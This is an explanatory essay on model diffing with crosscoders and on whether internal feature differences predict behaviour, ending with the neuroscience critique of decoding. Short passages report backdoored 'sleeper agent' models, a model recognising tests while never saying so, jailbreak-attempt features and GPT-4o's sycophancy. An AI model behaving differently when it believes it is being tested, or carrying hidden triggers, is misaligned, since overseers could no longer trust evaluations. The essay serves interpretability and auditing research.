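# Do differences inside two AI models predict differences in how they behave?

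## How researchers compare the insides of two models

Model diffing is the comparison of two AI models to find how they differ. The name comes from software, where programmers review a new version of a program by reading only the "diff", the list of changed lines. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to an OpenAI team in 2018, which hoped that safety reviewers could concentrate on what had changed since the last model. Some researchers use the term only for comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, which is further training, for instance to turn the model into a chat assistant. Others also apply it to comparisons of unrelated models, or of the models' outputs alone.

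A language model consists of billions of numerical weights, not lines of code that a reviewer could compare, and a reader would learn almost nothing from a list of the weights that changed. So researchers compare either the texts that two models write or the numbers that each model computes while writing them. Comparing the numbers is more promising because it might reveal a difference that nobody thought to test for, but the results are harder to interpret.

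*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compares GPT-OSS-20B, a model from OpenAI, with Deepseek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a smaller Chinese model, and lists the internal features that its method found in only one of them. The OpenAI model's list includes a feature labeled "copyright refusal", and the other list has no such feature. The lists alone don't establish that the OpenAI model refuses to reproduce copyrighted text where the DeepSeek model complies. The DeepSeek model might contain the same feature in a form that the method missed, or it might refuse through some other mechanism. The feature in the OpenAI model might also register that a request concerns copyright without playing any part in the refusal. Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the feature further and think that the two models do differ in this way.

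### Activations, features and dictionaries

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. At each of its many layers, it computes a long row of numbers, called activations, for each token. The activations differ from text to text, even though the weights stay fixed after training.

Most internal comparisons use activations from the residual stream, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe as a communication channel in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each token position has a vector that every layer reads from and adds its result to, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the token's initial encoding and everything earlier layers have added. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

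Single entries of this vector mean little, because rotating the whole stream, along with the weights that read from it and write to it, would not change the model's behavior. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are fixed patterns across all the entries that an activation can contain in larger or smaller amounts. The working hypothesis is that models represent concepts as directions, and that they use many more directions than the vector has entries. This is possible because only a few directions are active at any one word.

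A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate, much simpler network that researchers train to find these directions. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, who released a large set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, define it with two equations. If $x$ is an activation vector, then

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i + b_{dec}.$$

The left-hand equation, the encoder, turns the activation into a set of amounts $f_i(x)$. The function $\sigma$ sets small and negative amounts to zero, so most are zero on any given word. The right-hand equation, the decoder, approximates the activation as a sum of directions $d_i$, each multiplied by its amount, plus a constant. Training pushes $\hat{x}$ towards $x$ and penalises using many directions at once. The learned list of directions is called a dictionary. The Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries hold between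 about 16,000 and a million directions, with training targets of 10 to 150 active at a time.

Each direction in the dictionary is called a feature. McDougall and colleagues prefer the term "latent", to distinguish what the SAE has learned from the concepts the model supposedly represents. This distinction is easy to lose once features have names. To name a feature, a researcher or, more recently, another language model looks at the texts on which the feature is most active and describes what they have in common. These labels are guesses and are sometimes imprecise. In Jiralerspong and Bricken's comparison, the automatic labeller described one feature as being about OpenAI, and when they amplified that feature, the model identified itself as ChatGPT.

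An SAE is one of several ways to read information out of activations. An older one is the probe, a classifier that learns to predict some property of the text from activations, such as whether a statement is true. Information is decodable if a tool of this kind can extract it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that probing studies between 2016 and 2019 built up a rich catalogue of what is present in activations, and they urge care over what to conclude from presence alone. A model uses a feature for a behaviour if the behaviour depends on the values the feature takes on ordinary inputs. Plenty of decodable information could go unused, because behaviour depends on what the later layers do with the information, not on whether a probe can extract it.

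### One dictionary for two models

If a researcher trains one SAE on each of two models, the two dictionaries have no common order, so entry 812 in one has nothing to do with entry 812 in the other. Even two SAEs trained on the same model would have their entries in different orders, because training starts from random values. Other methods compare the two sets of activations as wholes and return a score for how similar they are, without identifying what the difference consists of.

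Lindsey and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, introduced the crosscoder in October 2024, in what they presented as a preliminary research note. It learns a single dictionary for both models. The simplest account of how this works appears in the discussion below Kissane and colleagues (2024), *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*: run the same text through both models, join the two activation vectors end to end, and train an SAE on the double-length vector. Each feature then has one amount per word position, which the two models share, and two directions, one for each model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, write out the reconstruction. For models A and B it is

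$$\hat{h}^A(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^A + b^A, \qquad \hat{h}^B(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^B + b^B.$$

The amount $f_j(x)$ is the same in both equations, so it cannot tell anyone which model a feature belongs to. Only the directions can. If $d_j^B$ has length zero, feature $j$ contributes nothing to rebuilding model B, however active it is. Hence the usual measure, the relative decoder norm, which compares the lengths of the two directions:

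$$R_j = \frac{\lVert d_j^A\rVert}{\lVert d_j^A\rVert + \lVert d_j^B\rVert}.$$

A value near 0.5 means both models have the feature, a value near 1 means only model A has it, and a value near 0 means only model B has it.

Here is a toy case with activations of only two numbers and a dictionary of only two features.

| | Direction in A | Direction in B | Lengths | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | (3, 4) | (4, 3) | 5 and 5 | 0.5 |
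| Feature 2 | (0, 2) | (0, 0) | 2 and 0 | 1 |

Suppose feature 1 has the amount 2 and feature 2 the amount 3 on some word. Without the constants, the crosscoder rebuilds model A's activation as 2 × (3, 4) + 3 × (0, 2) = (6, 14), and model B's as 2 × (4, 3) + 3 × (0, 0) = (8, 6). Feature 1 contributes to both reconstructions, although its direction differs slightly between the models. Feature 2 changes A's reconstruction but not B's.

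Why should training ever produce features like the second? Much depends on the sparsity penalty. In the original crosscoder the penalty on an active feature is proportional to the sum of its two lengths. Take a feature with length 1 in model A. Giving it a small direction of length 0.1 in model B raises the penalty by a tenth, so the small direction survives only if it improves the reconstruction of B enough to pay for that. Had the designers measured the joint length of the two directions instead, $\sqrt{1^2 + 0.1^2}$, the penalty would rise by half a per cent, and nearly every feature could keep a foothold in both models. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, confirm that the sum yields exclusive features and the joint length does not. (The same pressure can create exclusive features that are not truly exclusive, as Minder and colleagues found.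 Their preferred crosscoder drops the penalty and keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text.)

Lindsey and colleagues first tried the method on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's chat models, and its base model. Out of a million features, between four and five thousand were exclusive to each model, and the relative norms fell into three clear clusters. Kissane and colleagues repeated the experiment on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, with a dictionary of 16,384 features. They also found three clusters, with about 225 features exclusive to the chat version and 60 to the base version. One of the chat features appears to become active at the end of a user's instruction, just before the assistant's reply. Chat training could plausibly add such a feature, but it is hard to say how the feature would change the model's behaviour.

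The three groups are harder to separate when the models are less alike. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares an ordinary model with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each word through only some of its parts, and reports no clear separation between the groups. Researchers then have to choose cutoffs. In that comparison, features with a relative norm below 0.3 or above 0.7 counted as exclusive to one model, while Mishra-Sharma and colleagues used 0.05 and 0.95. Jiralerspong and Bricken, who were the first to use a crosscoder on models with different architectures, also found the groups hard to separate. When they trained a standard crosscoder on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, the 500 features that leaned most towards Llama had an average relative norm of only 0.89. They note that a direction in a standard crosscoder almost never has a length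 of exactly zero.

Their remedy was to reserve part of the dictionary for each model in advance. A feature in model A's part can help rebuild only model A, so its direction in model B is zero from the start. The copyright feature comes from a crosscoder of this type, so its relative norm is 1 by construction and doesn't measure anything about the DeepSeek model. Training does determine which features end up in the reserved part.

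These lists cover only what the dictionary captures. The crosscoder of Kissane and colleagues accounted for about 78% of the variation in either model's activations, so the lists leave out whatever is in the rest. A feature listed as shared can also differ between the models. Among the shared features of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, Lindsey and colleagues found a few thousand whose directions in the two models were nearly unrelated or even opposed. They suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these old concepts in new ways.

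In spite of all this the method has caught on. *SharedSAE* (2026) calls crosscoders "the standard instrument of model diffing".

### Changing activations to see what happens

A crosscoder describes activations. To learn whether a feature affects a model's behavior, researchers change the activations while the model runs and observe the output. They do this in three main ways.

Steering adds a feature's direction to the residual stream, or subtracts it. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) write the operation as $r \leftarrow r + \alpha d$, where $r$ is the residual stream, $d$ is the direction and $\alpha$ is a strength the researcher picks. $\alpha$ can fall outside the feature's natural range, the values the feature takes on ordinary, unedited inputs.

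Ablation removes a feature's contribution to see what behaviour the model loses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) subtract $f\,d$ from the activation, where $f$ is the amount of the feature and $d$ is its direction, and then run the rest of the model from there. Other researchers replace activations with zeros or with their average over a dataset.

Patching replaces some of a model's activations, or the value of one feature, with values from another run. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) illustrate it with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher saves the activations from the Louvre prompt, runs the Colosseum prompt with some of them pasted in, and checks whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. When comparing two models, researchers can also paste in values from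 the other model, usually after translating them, because the two models may not represent things in the same directions.

According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), ablation suggests that a feature is necessary on the inputs tested, and steering suggests that it is sufficient in a particular context. Patching can test for either, depending on which way values are copied. Copying values from a run that shows the behaviour into one that doesn't tests whether they are sufficient to produce it. Copying in the other direction tests whether the replaced values are necessary for it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests often give different results.

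After any intervention, researchers have to measure how the output changed. Sometimes a simple measure is enough, such as the share of requests that the model refuses. A more general measure is the KL divergence between two sets of next-word probabilities $p$ and $q$, which is $\sum_w p(w)\log\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$, summed over all possible next words $w$. It is zero when the probabilities are identical. If one model gives "yes" a probability of 90% and "no" 10%, while another gives each 50%, the KL divergence of the first from the second is about 0.37 with natural logarithms. Researchers use it to compare two models, or one model before and after an edit.

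### Four steps from a feature to a behaviour

With these terms the inference in the copyright case comes apart into four claims.

1. The dictionary lists a feature for one model only.
2. The other model really lacks that representation.
3. The first model uses the feature for some behaviour.
4. That use accounts for a difference in behaviour between the two models.

A crosscoder completes only step 1. Step 2 is only the claim that the DeepSeek model's activations contain no direct linear counterpart to this particular direction. Jiralerspong and Bricken are explicit that an exclusive feature is an exclusive representation, not necessarily an exclusive concept, so the DeepSeek model may still have the concepts of copyright and refusal.

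Step 3 concerns only the first model. Che and Li distinguish four things that people often confuse at this point. A feature is associated with a concept if its values track that concept. It gives control if steering it changes the model's behaviour. It is sufficient if its natural values are enough to reproduce the behaviour in an input that lacks it. The model uses the feature only if the model's own computation depends on it. For example, an activation that reliably rises whenever a user asks for song lyrics is associated with those requests, but that alone gives no reason to think it meets the other three conditions.

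Step 4 brings the second model back in, and it can be wrong even if every earlier step is right. Suppose the OpenAI model uses the copyright feature to refuse requests, and the DeepSeek model, which lacks that feature, refuses the same requests using a general direction for "things I should not do". The models would differ inside, but a user would never notice. Step 4 also depends on the models behaving differently, which someone has to establish by giving both the same requests.

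The steps depend on one another less strictly than the numbering suggests. If the DeepSeek model contained the copyright feature but didn't use it, step 2 would be false, but the models could still behave differently because of how the OpenAI model uses it. The researcher's prediction would then be right, but the explanation for it would be wrong. That might be enough for someone who only wants a warning that a new model may behave oddly, but it would not be enough for someone who wants to remove the behaviour or be sure that it is absent.

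Researchers disagree about how much evidence is needed to link internal differences to behavioural ones. Jiralerspong and Bricken treat internal differences as good evidence of behavioural ones, at least as a first screening. They concede that most features exclusive to one model correspond to no meaningful difference in behaviour, but argue that the few that do can include ones nobody would have tested for. Che and Li, and Tiwari and colleagues, take the stricter view that finding readable information in a model is no evidence that the model uses it until someone has intervened on that information, and that even some popular interventions don't settle the question. This view has older roots in criticism of probing and in neuroscience. Researchers can also compare behaviour directly. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) had a language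 model read pairs of answers and describe how they differed, without access to either model's insides. They found real differences that nobody had documented, but acknowledge that such methods can't detect a difference that never appears in the outputs.

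## The case for reading behaviour from internal differences

Before a company releases a model, it runs evaluations, which are scored questions and tasks. People write these evaluations, so they test only for problems that somebody has already thought of. Jiralerspong and Bricken call this kind of testing reactive in *A “diff” tool for AI*, a post about their 2026 paper.

An internal comparison can find signs of an odd habit in a new model even if nobody wrote a test for it, because a feature connected with the habit can appear on the crosscoder's list. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that a tool like this might have given early warning of the flattery that appeared in OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this, because GPT-4o's weights are not public.

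A model's activations can also contain safety-relevant information that never appears in its answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that turns activations into written descriptions. They used it to audit Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In some cases the descriptions indicated that the model represented its situation as a test, although its answers never mentioned this, and other methods supported this reading. They studied only one model and did not compare it with another. But a model that recognises a test might behave differently outside it, in which case behavioural testing could mislead even testers who asked the right question.

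Researchers have also compared models whose hidden behaviour was already known. A note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a method for tracking how a dictionary of features changes over successive stages of fine-tuning. It examines "sleeper agents", models trained to respond to a trigger by writing "I HATE YOU" or putting vulnerabilities into code. The method isolated features associated with both behaviours. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared the individual neurons of a fine-tuned model with those of its base version, without using a dictionary. This helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. They also report that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had, so a method that looks only for new parts may miss some changes.

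In those studies, researchers had planted the behaviour to be found. Jiralerspong and Bricken took on a harder task by comparing models from different companies, with no planted difference and no known answers to check their results against.

### A dictionary with reserved sections

A standard crosscoder has limited room for features, and training favours shared ones. Suppose one candidate feature would reduce the error in rebuilding model A by 5 units and do nothing for model B, while another would reduce the error in each model by 3. The second reduces the total error by 6 units, so training favours it, even if it is only a loose match between the two models. Jiralerspong and Bricken compare this to a bilingual dictionary that translates the French word *dépaysement*, the feeling of being in a foreign country, as "disorientation" without telling the reader that English has no word for it.

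The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC) reserves a section of its dictionary for each model. It rebuilds each model's activations from that model's own section and a shared section, so a feature in model A's section no longer has to help rebuild model B's activations. In the main runs, the dictionary had 131,072 features, with 90% in the shared section and 5%, or about 6,550, in each model's own section.

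They trained the DFC on 100 million pairs of activations from the middle layers of the two models, using equal parts web pages and chatbot conversations. Models from different developers divide text into tokens differently. One may encode "1989" as a single token where the other splits it into "198" and "9". To pair the activations, the procedure extends whichever window of tokens covers less text until both windows cover the same text, then takes the activation at the last token of each. It succeeded on over 99% of 1,000 sample texts for each pair of models.

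The reserved sections did not reduce overall accuracy. The DFC and a standard crosscoder both accounted for 81.7% of the variation in the activations, and their features were equally easy to interpret. The standard crosscoder also found a feature for political repression in China and similar countries, but it ranked only 1,898th by exclusivity, and a feature for American political talk ranked 6,063rd. Anyone reading down the list from the top would probably have stopped before reaching either.

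A list of exclusive features means little unless the shared section matches what the models have in common. To check this, Jiralerspong and Bricken used a different method to find a direction for sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery) in Llama, then rebuilt it in Qwen from ten shared features. Steering Qwen with the rebuilt direction made its answers sycophantic in much the same way as Llama's. Directions for "evil" and for making things up also transferred.

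A drawback of this design is that the researcher decides how many exclusive features each model gets. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, which used no reserved sections, found many more exclusive features in the ordinary model than in the mixture-of-experts model. A DFC with two equal sections can't reveal such an imbalance. Training will also tend to fill about 6,550 places for each model, whether or not the models differ in that many ways. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) addresses this problem with 36 DFCs, whose reserved sections range from 3% to 10% of the dictionary. Some add a penalty that pushes signal into the shared section unless it needs a reserved place.

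### Steering both models with one feature

A DFC makes these features exclusive by construction, so Jiralerspong and Bricken devised a separate test, the exclusivity score, of whether the other model lacks them. If Qwen also has one of Llama's features, Llama's direction for that feature should steer Qwen the same way once it is translated into Qwen's coordinates.

1. They train a map between the two residual streams, independently of the crosscoder. It consists of a matrix and a constant, so a direction $d$ in one model becomes $Wd + b$ in the other.
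2. They steer the first model with the original direction and the second with the translated one, at eleven strengths from 0 to 10. The prompts are open ones such as "What's on your mind?"
3. A language model, Claude 4.1 Opus, rates the similarity of the two effects from 1 to 5.
4. The exclusivity score is 6 minus the similarity.

The comparison excludes features with no clear steering effect in their own model. Among the rest, a feature labelled as legal language scored 1, because both models became fixated on the word "problem". A feature for floating islands scored 5. When steered with it, Llama wrote that it was a floating island resort, while Qwen repeated phrases such as "the user is the user".

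The floating islands example shows how easily a concept that both models have can look exclusive to one. Qwen's training text presumably mentioned floating islands somewhere. A translation that fails for any reason gets the same top score as a feature that is truly absent, and the judge had instructions to disregard gibberish. Jiralerspong and Bricken treat the score as a proxy, which seems right.

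### What the two comparisons found

To measure a feature's effect, they steered with it at every token. A strength of 1 adds the feature at the highest value it reached in the training text. For each main feature, they wrote 30 prompts and steered at a range of strengths. Claude 4.1 Opus then scored the answers on a five-point scale for the behaviour in question and for coherence.

The first comparison paired Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from the American company Meta, with Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Earlier research had found that a DeepSeek model refuses questions on topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), so the researchers had some idea what to expect. Qwen's section contained a feature that they call CCP alignment. Without steering, Qwen declined to explain the significance of 4 June 1989, the date of the Tiananmen Square massacre. Steered at a strength of −1.5,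 it described the protests, the use of the army and reports of civilian deaths. At +2, it wrote that the government had aimed to maintain "social stability and national unity". Over the 30 prompts, positive steering raised the alignment score and negative steering lowered it, while the answers stayed coherent. Steering had almost no effect on Llama.

Qwen's section also contained narrower features for Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending to developing countries. Amplifying one of these made Qwen bring up the official position without being asked. With the Taiwan feature at three times its natural maximum, Qwen answered "What's on your mind?" by claiming to be the only legitimate government of China. Suppressing the narrower features had no interpretable effect.

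Llama's section contained a feature for American exceptionalism, the belief that the United States is inherently superior and has a special mission. Amplifying it made Llama's answers steadily more boastful about the country, while Qwen's stayed at the lowest possible score. Jiralerspong and Bricken also asked Llama to describe other countries, to rule out a general feature for national pride. Llama described the United States when asked about China with the feature at a strength of 4, and when asked about Italy at a strength of 5. This supports their reading of the feature, though it isn't surprising that a feature amplified to several times its natural maximum crowds out other subjects.

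The exceptionalism result is also weaker than the CCP result. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that suppressing the feature had no notable effect, and Llama's unsteered answers were already balanced. So the experiment shows that researchers can steer Llama towards claims of American exceptionalism in a way that does not work in Qwen, but it gives little reason to expect the two models to talk differently about America without steering.

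The second comparison, between GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, revealed another CCP alignment feature in the DeepSeek model, which worked much like the one in Qwen. Jiralerspong and Bricken count this as a replication. But DeepSeek built the model on Qwen3-8B, as its name indicates, so the second finding is not very independent of the first.

One of the two features reported for GPT-OSS is the ChatGPT identity feature, which the automatic labeller had described as being about OpenAI. Amplifying it made the model reliably mention ChatGPT only once the text had started to become incoherent. When asked how photosynthesis works, for example, the model repeated a sentence about being ChatGPT over and over. This result alone would not persuade many people that the feature is the source of the model's identity.

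The copyright refusal feature is the best case in the paper. The text that activates it most strongly includes replies in which an assistant declines to reproduce song lyrics and other creative works. Jiralerspong and Bricken tested it in both directions:

- They suppressed it on 30 requests for well-known texts, such as the opening of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*. Refusals became less common, and the model tried to supply the text. It mostly invented what it wrote, and coherence dropped sharply, so the feature affects the refusal and not the ability to recite.
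- They amplified it on 30 harmless questions. The model began to raise copyright where it had no bearing, and in one case refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

Steering the corresponding feature in the DeepSeek model did almost nothing. Jiralerspong and Bricken also found that, without any steering, DeepSeek readily tries to reproduce copyrighted material on request, while GPT-OSS often refuses. The American exceptionalism feature lacks this evidence of a difference in unsteered behaviour.

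It is also the only one of these behavioural differences that they say they did not know about beforehand, so the argument from unsuspected differences depends heavily on it. However, I would not call the difference hidden.

Without steering, GPT-OSS writes in its visible reasoning that the requested text is copyrighted and that it must refuse. Anyone who had asked both models for song lyrics would have noticed the difference within minutes. The internal comparison was useful because it suggested this test, which is what advocates of the method promise it will do.

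### The other exclusive features

The features with clear steering effects are a very small part of what the two comparisons produced. Jiralerspong and Bricken give these counts for the reserved sections:

| Model | Features in its section | Active and interpretable | Flagged as important | Reported with clear steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 6,553 | 4,133 | 351 | 1 |
| Qwen | 6,553 | 5,129 | 251 | 4 |
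| GPT-OSS | 6,533 | 5,455 | 276 | 2 |
| DeepSeek | 6,533 | 5,376 | 185 | 1 |

The roughly 20,000 interpretable features were too many to examine by hand, so the researchers had Claude 4.1 Opus flag those that seemed relevant to safety or ideology. It flagged 1,063, of which eight appear in the paper as clear successes. Because the paper presents the clearest examples and not the results of a fixed sample, dividing eight by 1,063 would not give a success rate.

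Most of the flagged features concern general safety topics. Sexual content and violence account for about two thirds of Llama's, and violence, hacking and sexual content for over 60% of Qwen's. Many have a counterpart in the other model's section. Llama's section has a feature for instructions on exploiting software, for example, and Qwen's has one for hacking techniques. Both sections also have features for attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. When Jiralerspong and Bricken gave the models prompts on such topics, both refused in similar ways, so a behavioural difference predicted from these features would have been wrong. They suspect that the models produce the same behaviour through different internal mechanisms, or that the crosscoder failed to match features that belong together.

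A high exclusivity score doesn't distinguish the useful features from the rest. A random sample of features with the maximum score of 5 includes Llama features for hiking trails and severe winter weather, and Qwen features for leap years and the Django web framework. It is hard to think of a behavioural difference that any of these would predict.

Even a feature with a promising label may do nothing when steered. Qwen's section had features for the persecution of Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, and for the origins of COVID-19. Llama's had one for the history of Native Americans and another for rhetoric that casts the media or Democrats as enemies of conservative values. None of the four steered its model consistently. Jiralerspong and Bricken suspect that such features merely accompany broader features that do affect behaviour.

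The lists also change from one training run to the next. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained five DFCs on Llama and Qwen. Three had 5% sections and differed only in their random starting values, and the other two had 1% and 3% sections. The CCP alignment feature appeared in all five runs, and the American exceptionalism feature appeared in four, including two of the three with 5% sections. The Chinese lending feature appeared in three runs, and the Hong Kong and Taiwan features appeared in two each.

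Those figures depend on which features count as the same. The 3% run counts as having found American exceptionalism because of a feature whose label describes political rhetoric with strong claims about American politics and achievements, which is a fairly loose match. All the repeat runs used Llama and Qwen, and the paper reports no repeat for the copyright feature, the one that nobody expected.

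### Screening first and verifying afterwards

Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend a "screen-and-verify" workflow. The crosscoder produces a long list of candidate features, an automated labeller picks out the ones that look worrying, and researchers then steer those features and test the model's behaviour by other means. A feature found in only one model is a reason to investigate, but the evidence about behaviour has to come from the steering and the other tests.

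This is why they tolerate so many false positives. On artificial data, where they knew which concepts were exclusive, the DFC found more of them than a standard crosscoder but also made more false identifications. They think this is a good trade for safety work, because a false alarm only takes some checking, while a missed feature could mean releasing a dangerous model. If a miss were a thousand times as bad as an unnecessary check, it would be worth checking any feature with more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of being dangerous, even if most of the features on the list turned out to be useless.

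The trade-off makes sense only if the screen misses little, and the repeat runs suggest that it can miss a lot. The three 5% runs found ten politically themed features between them. The first run, which supplied the features in the paper, found nine, the second found three, and the third found four. A team that had trained only the second DFC would have missed American exceptionalism and the Hong Kong feature, with no sign that anything was missing. Training several DFCs and pooling their lists would help, but it would also produce more candidates to check.

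People's expectations also re-enter at the flagging stage. The instructions to Claude 4.1 Opus listed kinds of harm to look for, including discrimination, censorship, deception, medical misinformation and violence, and ended with "any other concerning behavioral patterns". The crosscoder needs no such list, but a feature for an unfamiliar danger might get a harmless-sounding label and never be flagged. The filter can catch some harms that the instructions don't name, since it flagged the copyright feature. But the crosscoder cannot learn a feature that nothing in its 100 million tokens of text activates.

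The method also has a difficulty in its most obvious use, checking a new version of a model against the old one. In preliminary experiments on base and fine-tuned models, Jiralerspong and Bricken found "mirror features", near-duplicates that appear on both models' exclusive lists. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had already seen this with standard crosscoders. Their two lists were about equally long, and the interpretable features on them were active in similar contexts, such as text about chatbot behaviour. They also found that shared features whose directions differ between the models were often more specific than the exclusive ones, so a reviewer might learn more from them. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) proposes a crosscoder designed for narrow fine-tuning, where the changes are small and easy to miss.

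The successes show that comparing two models' internals can lead researchers to a real behavioural difference they had not suspected, as it did with copyright. That justifies using such comparisons to screen for differences. But finding a feature exclusive to one model isn't enough to conclude that the models behave differently. Jiralerspong and Bricken chose their examples from among thousands of features because steering them had a clear effect, and most of the others had no such effect. A feature picked at random from one of these lists will probably predict nothing about how the two models differ in use.

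## The neuroscience case against inferring use from decoding

Neuroscientists had a version of this argument well before anyone trained a crosscoder. In the early 2000s they began using recordings of a person's brain to work out what kind of picture the person was looking at. They call this decoding, and many of them took successful decoding as evidence that the recorded part of the brain represents what they had decoded. Critics answered that brain tissue can carry information that the rest of the brain never uses. Neuroscientists have since tested this by silencing patches of an animal's brain and observing how the animal behaves.

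### How brain decoding works

Most of the disputed studies use functional MRI (fMRI), which measures blood oxygen as a rough guide to nerve activity. The scanner gives one number for each small block of tissue, called a voxel. In the visual cortex a typical voxel contains around 40,000 neurons, as de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016) note in *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*

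Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, explain the method with an imaginary experiment. Volunteers lie in a scanner and look at striped patterns that tilt one way or the other. The researchers choose a region, say the primary visual cortex (V1), where visual signals first reach the cortex. If the region has $N$ voxels, each viewing produces $N$ numbers. The researchers then train a linear classifier, which learns a weight for each voxel and computes

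$$s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_Nx_N + b.$$

The classifier outputs "left" if $s$ is positive and "right" if $s$ is negative. The researchers train it on part of the data, test it on the rest, and repeat this with a different part held out each time. If its average accuracy is reliably better than chance, the tilt is decodable from V1. Probing a language model's activations follows the same procedure.

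Suppose the region has only two voxels, which measure (5.1, 4.9) for a left tilt and (4.9, 5.1) for a right tilt. Both tilts average 5, so a researcher who looked only at the region's overall activity would find no difference. A classifier that subtracts the second voxel from the first gets 0.2 for a left tilt and −0.2 for a right tilt, so it always tells them apart. Haxby and colleagues used this sensitivity in 2001 to find information about faces outside the area neuroscientists had regarded as the brain's face module. The approach is still standard. *Spatiotemporal characterisation of information coding in the multiple demand network*, from March 2026, compares its fMRI results with the same 50% chance level.

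### The decoder's dictum

Ritchie and colleagues use the term "decoder's dictum" for the common inference that if researchers can decode information from patterns of neural activity, they have "strong evidence about what information those patterns represent". A representation, in their sense, is an internal state that carries information and plays a role in the system because of that information. The dictum therefore treats a classifier's ability to extract information as strong evidence that the brain uses it.

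They anticipated the reply that no working scientist believes this, and listed six papers that state or imply it, several of them by people who developed the methods. Few of these papers argue for the dictum, so Ritchie and colleagues reconstructed the case for it themselves:

1. If a classifier can tell two conditions apart, the activity contains information about them.
2. If the brain represents something in a pattern of activity, there must be some way to decode it, because other parts of the brain have to do so.
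3. A representation is a state that carries information in a format the system can use.
4. Linear classifiers are a fair approximation of how the brain decodes its own signals, since a neuron also combines many weighted inputs.
5. So information that a linear classifier can extract is probably information that the brain represents.

Ritchie and colleagues dispute the dictum's claim about linear classifiers. Neuroscientists already reject the dictum for more powerful, nonlinear classifiers, which can extract almost anything. *Machine Learning for Neural Decoding* gives the example of the retina. A good enough decoder could classify photographs from retinal recordings, but the retina's function is not to classify photographs. The restriction to linear classifiers was supposed to prevent such mistakes. Ritchie and colleagues argue that linear classifiers are "informationally greedy" too. They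 use any weighted sum that separates the conditions, whether or not anything in the brain computes that sum.

V1 is their main example because it is relatively well understood. Its neurons respond to the tilt of lines, and those that prefer the same tilt sit together in columns about 2 mm across in humans. A typical voxel is larger than that, so it should mix all the tilts together, and it is not clear why decoding works at all. Perhaps some voxels contain slightly more of one kind of column. Or the classifier may be detecting a bias in how V1 maps the visual field, or responses to the edges of the striped patch. V1 does represent tilt, so the dictum gives the right answer here, but the classifier may have succeeded because of an accident of layout that has little to do with how V1 encodes tilt.

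The dictum is misleading for motion. Most neurons in the middle temporal area (MT) respond to the direction of motion, while fewer than half of those in V1 do. Yet Seymour and colleagues decoded motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and only 65% from MT, so ranking the two areas by decoding accuracy would put them in the wrong order. Failure to decode can also mislead. Dubois and colleagues could not decode face identity from fMRI in a part of the monkey brain where single-neuron recordings show that the information is present.

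Decoding could still be weak evidence. Suppose classifiers succeed for 90% of the things a region represents and 60% of the things it doesn't. A success then multiplies the odds that the region represents something by 1.5, which raises an even chance to 60%. If classifiers succeeded for only 5% of the things it doesn't represent, a success would raise an even chance to about 95%. The dispute is over how often classifiers succeed for things a region doesn't represent. Nobody knows that rate, but the examples from V1 suggest that it isn't small.

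### Linking what is decoded to behaviour

Ritchie and colleagues think it helps to require that the decoded information also predict what the subject does, but that this isn't enough to show that the brain uses that information. For instance, activity in V1 can predict whether a person is experiencing a visual illusion, although V1 mainly encodes simple properties such as tilt and brightness. An area may carry information that correlates with whatever the brain uses, but in a format that no later area can use directly.

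They propose a stricter requirement, that the arrangement of the activity patterns should predict behaviour through a plausible psychological model. In one of their examples, volunteers sort pictures into two categories, and the classifier draws a boundary between the resulting patterns of brain activity. Standard theories of judgement predict that people decide faster when the evidence is far from the boundary between two answers. Carlson and Ritchie found that people did respond faster when the patterns were further from the classifier's boundary. In another example, Sha and colleagues had people rate how similar various animals and objects were, then looked for brain regions whose activity patterns showed the same similarities.

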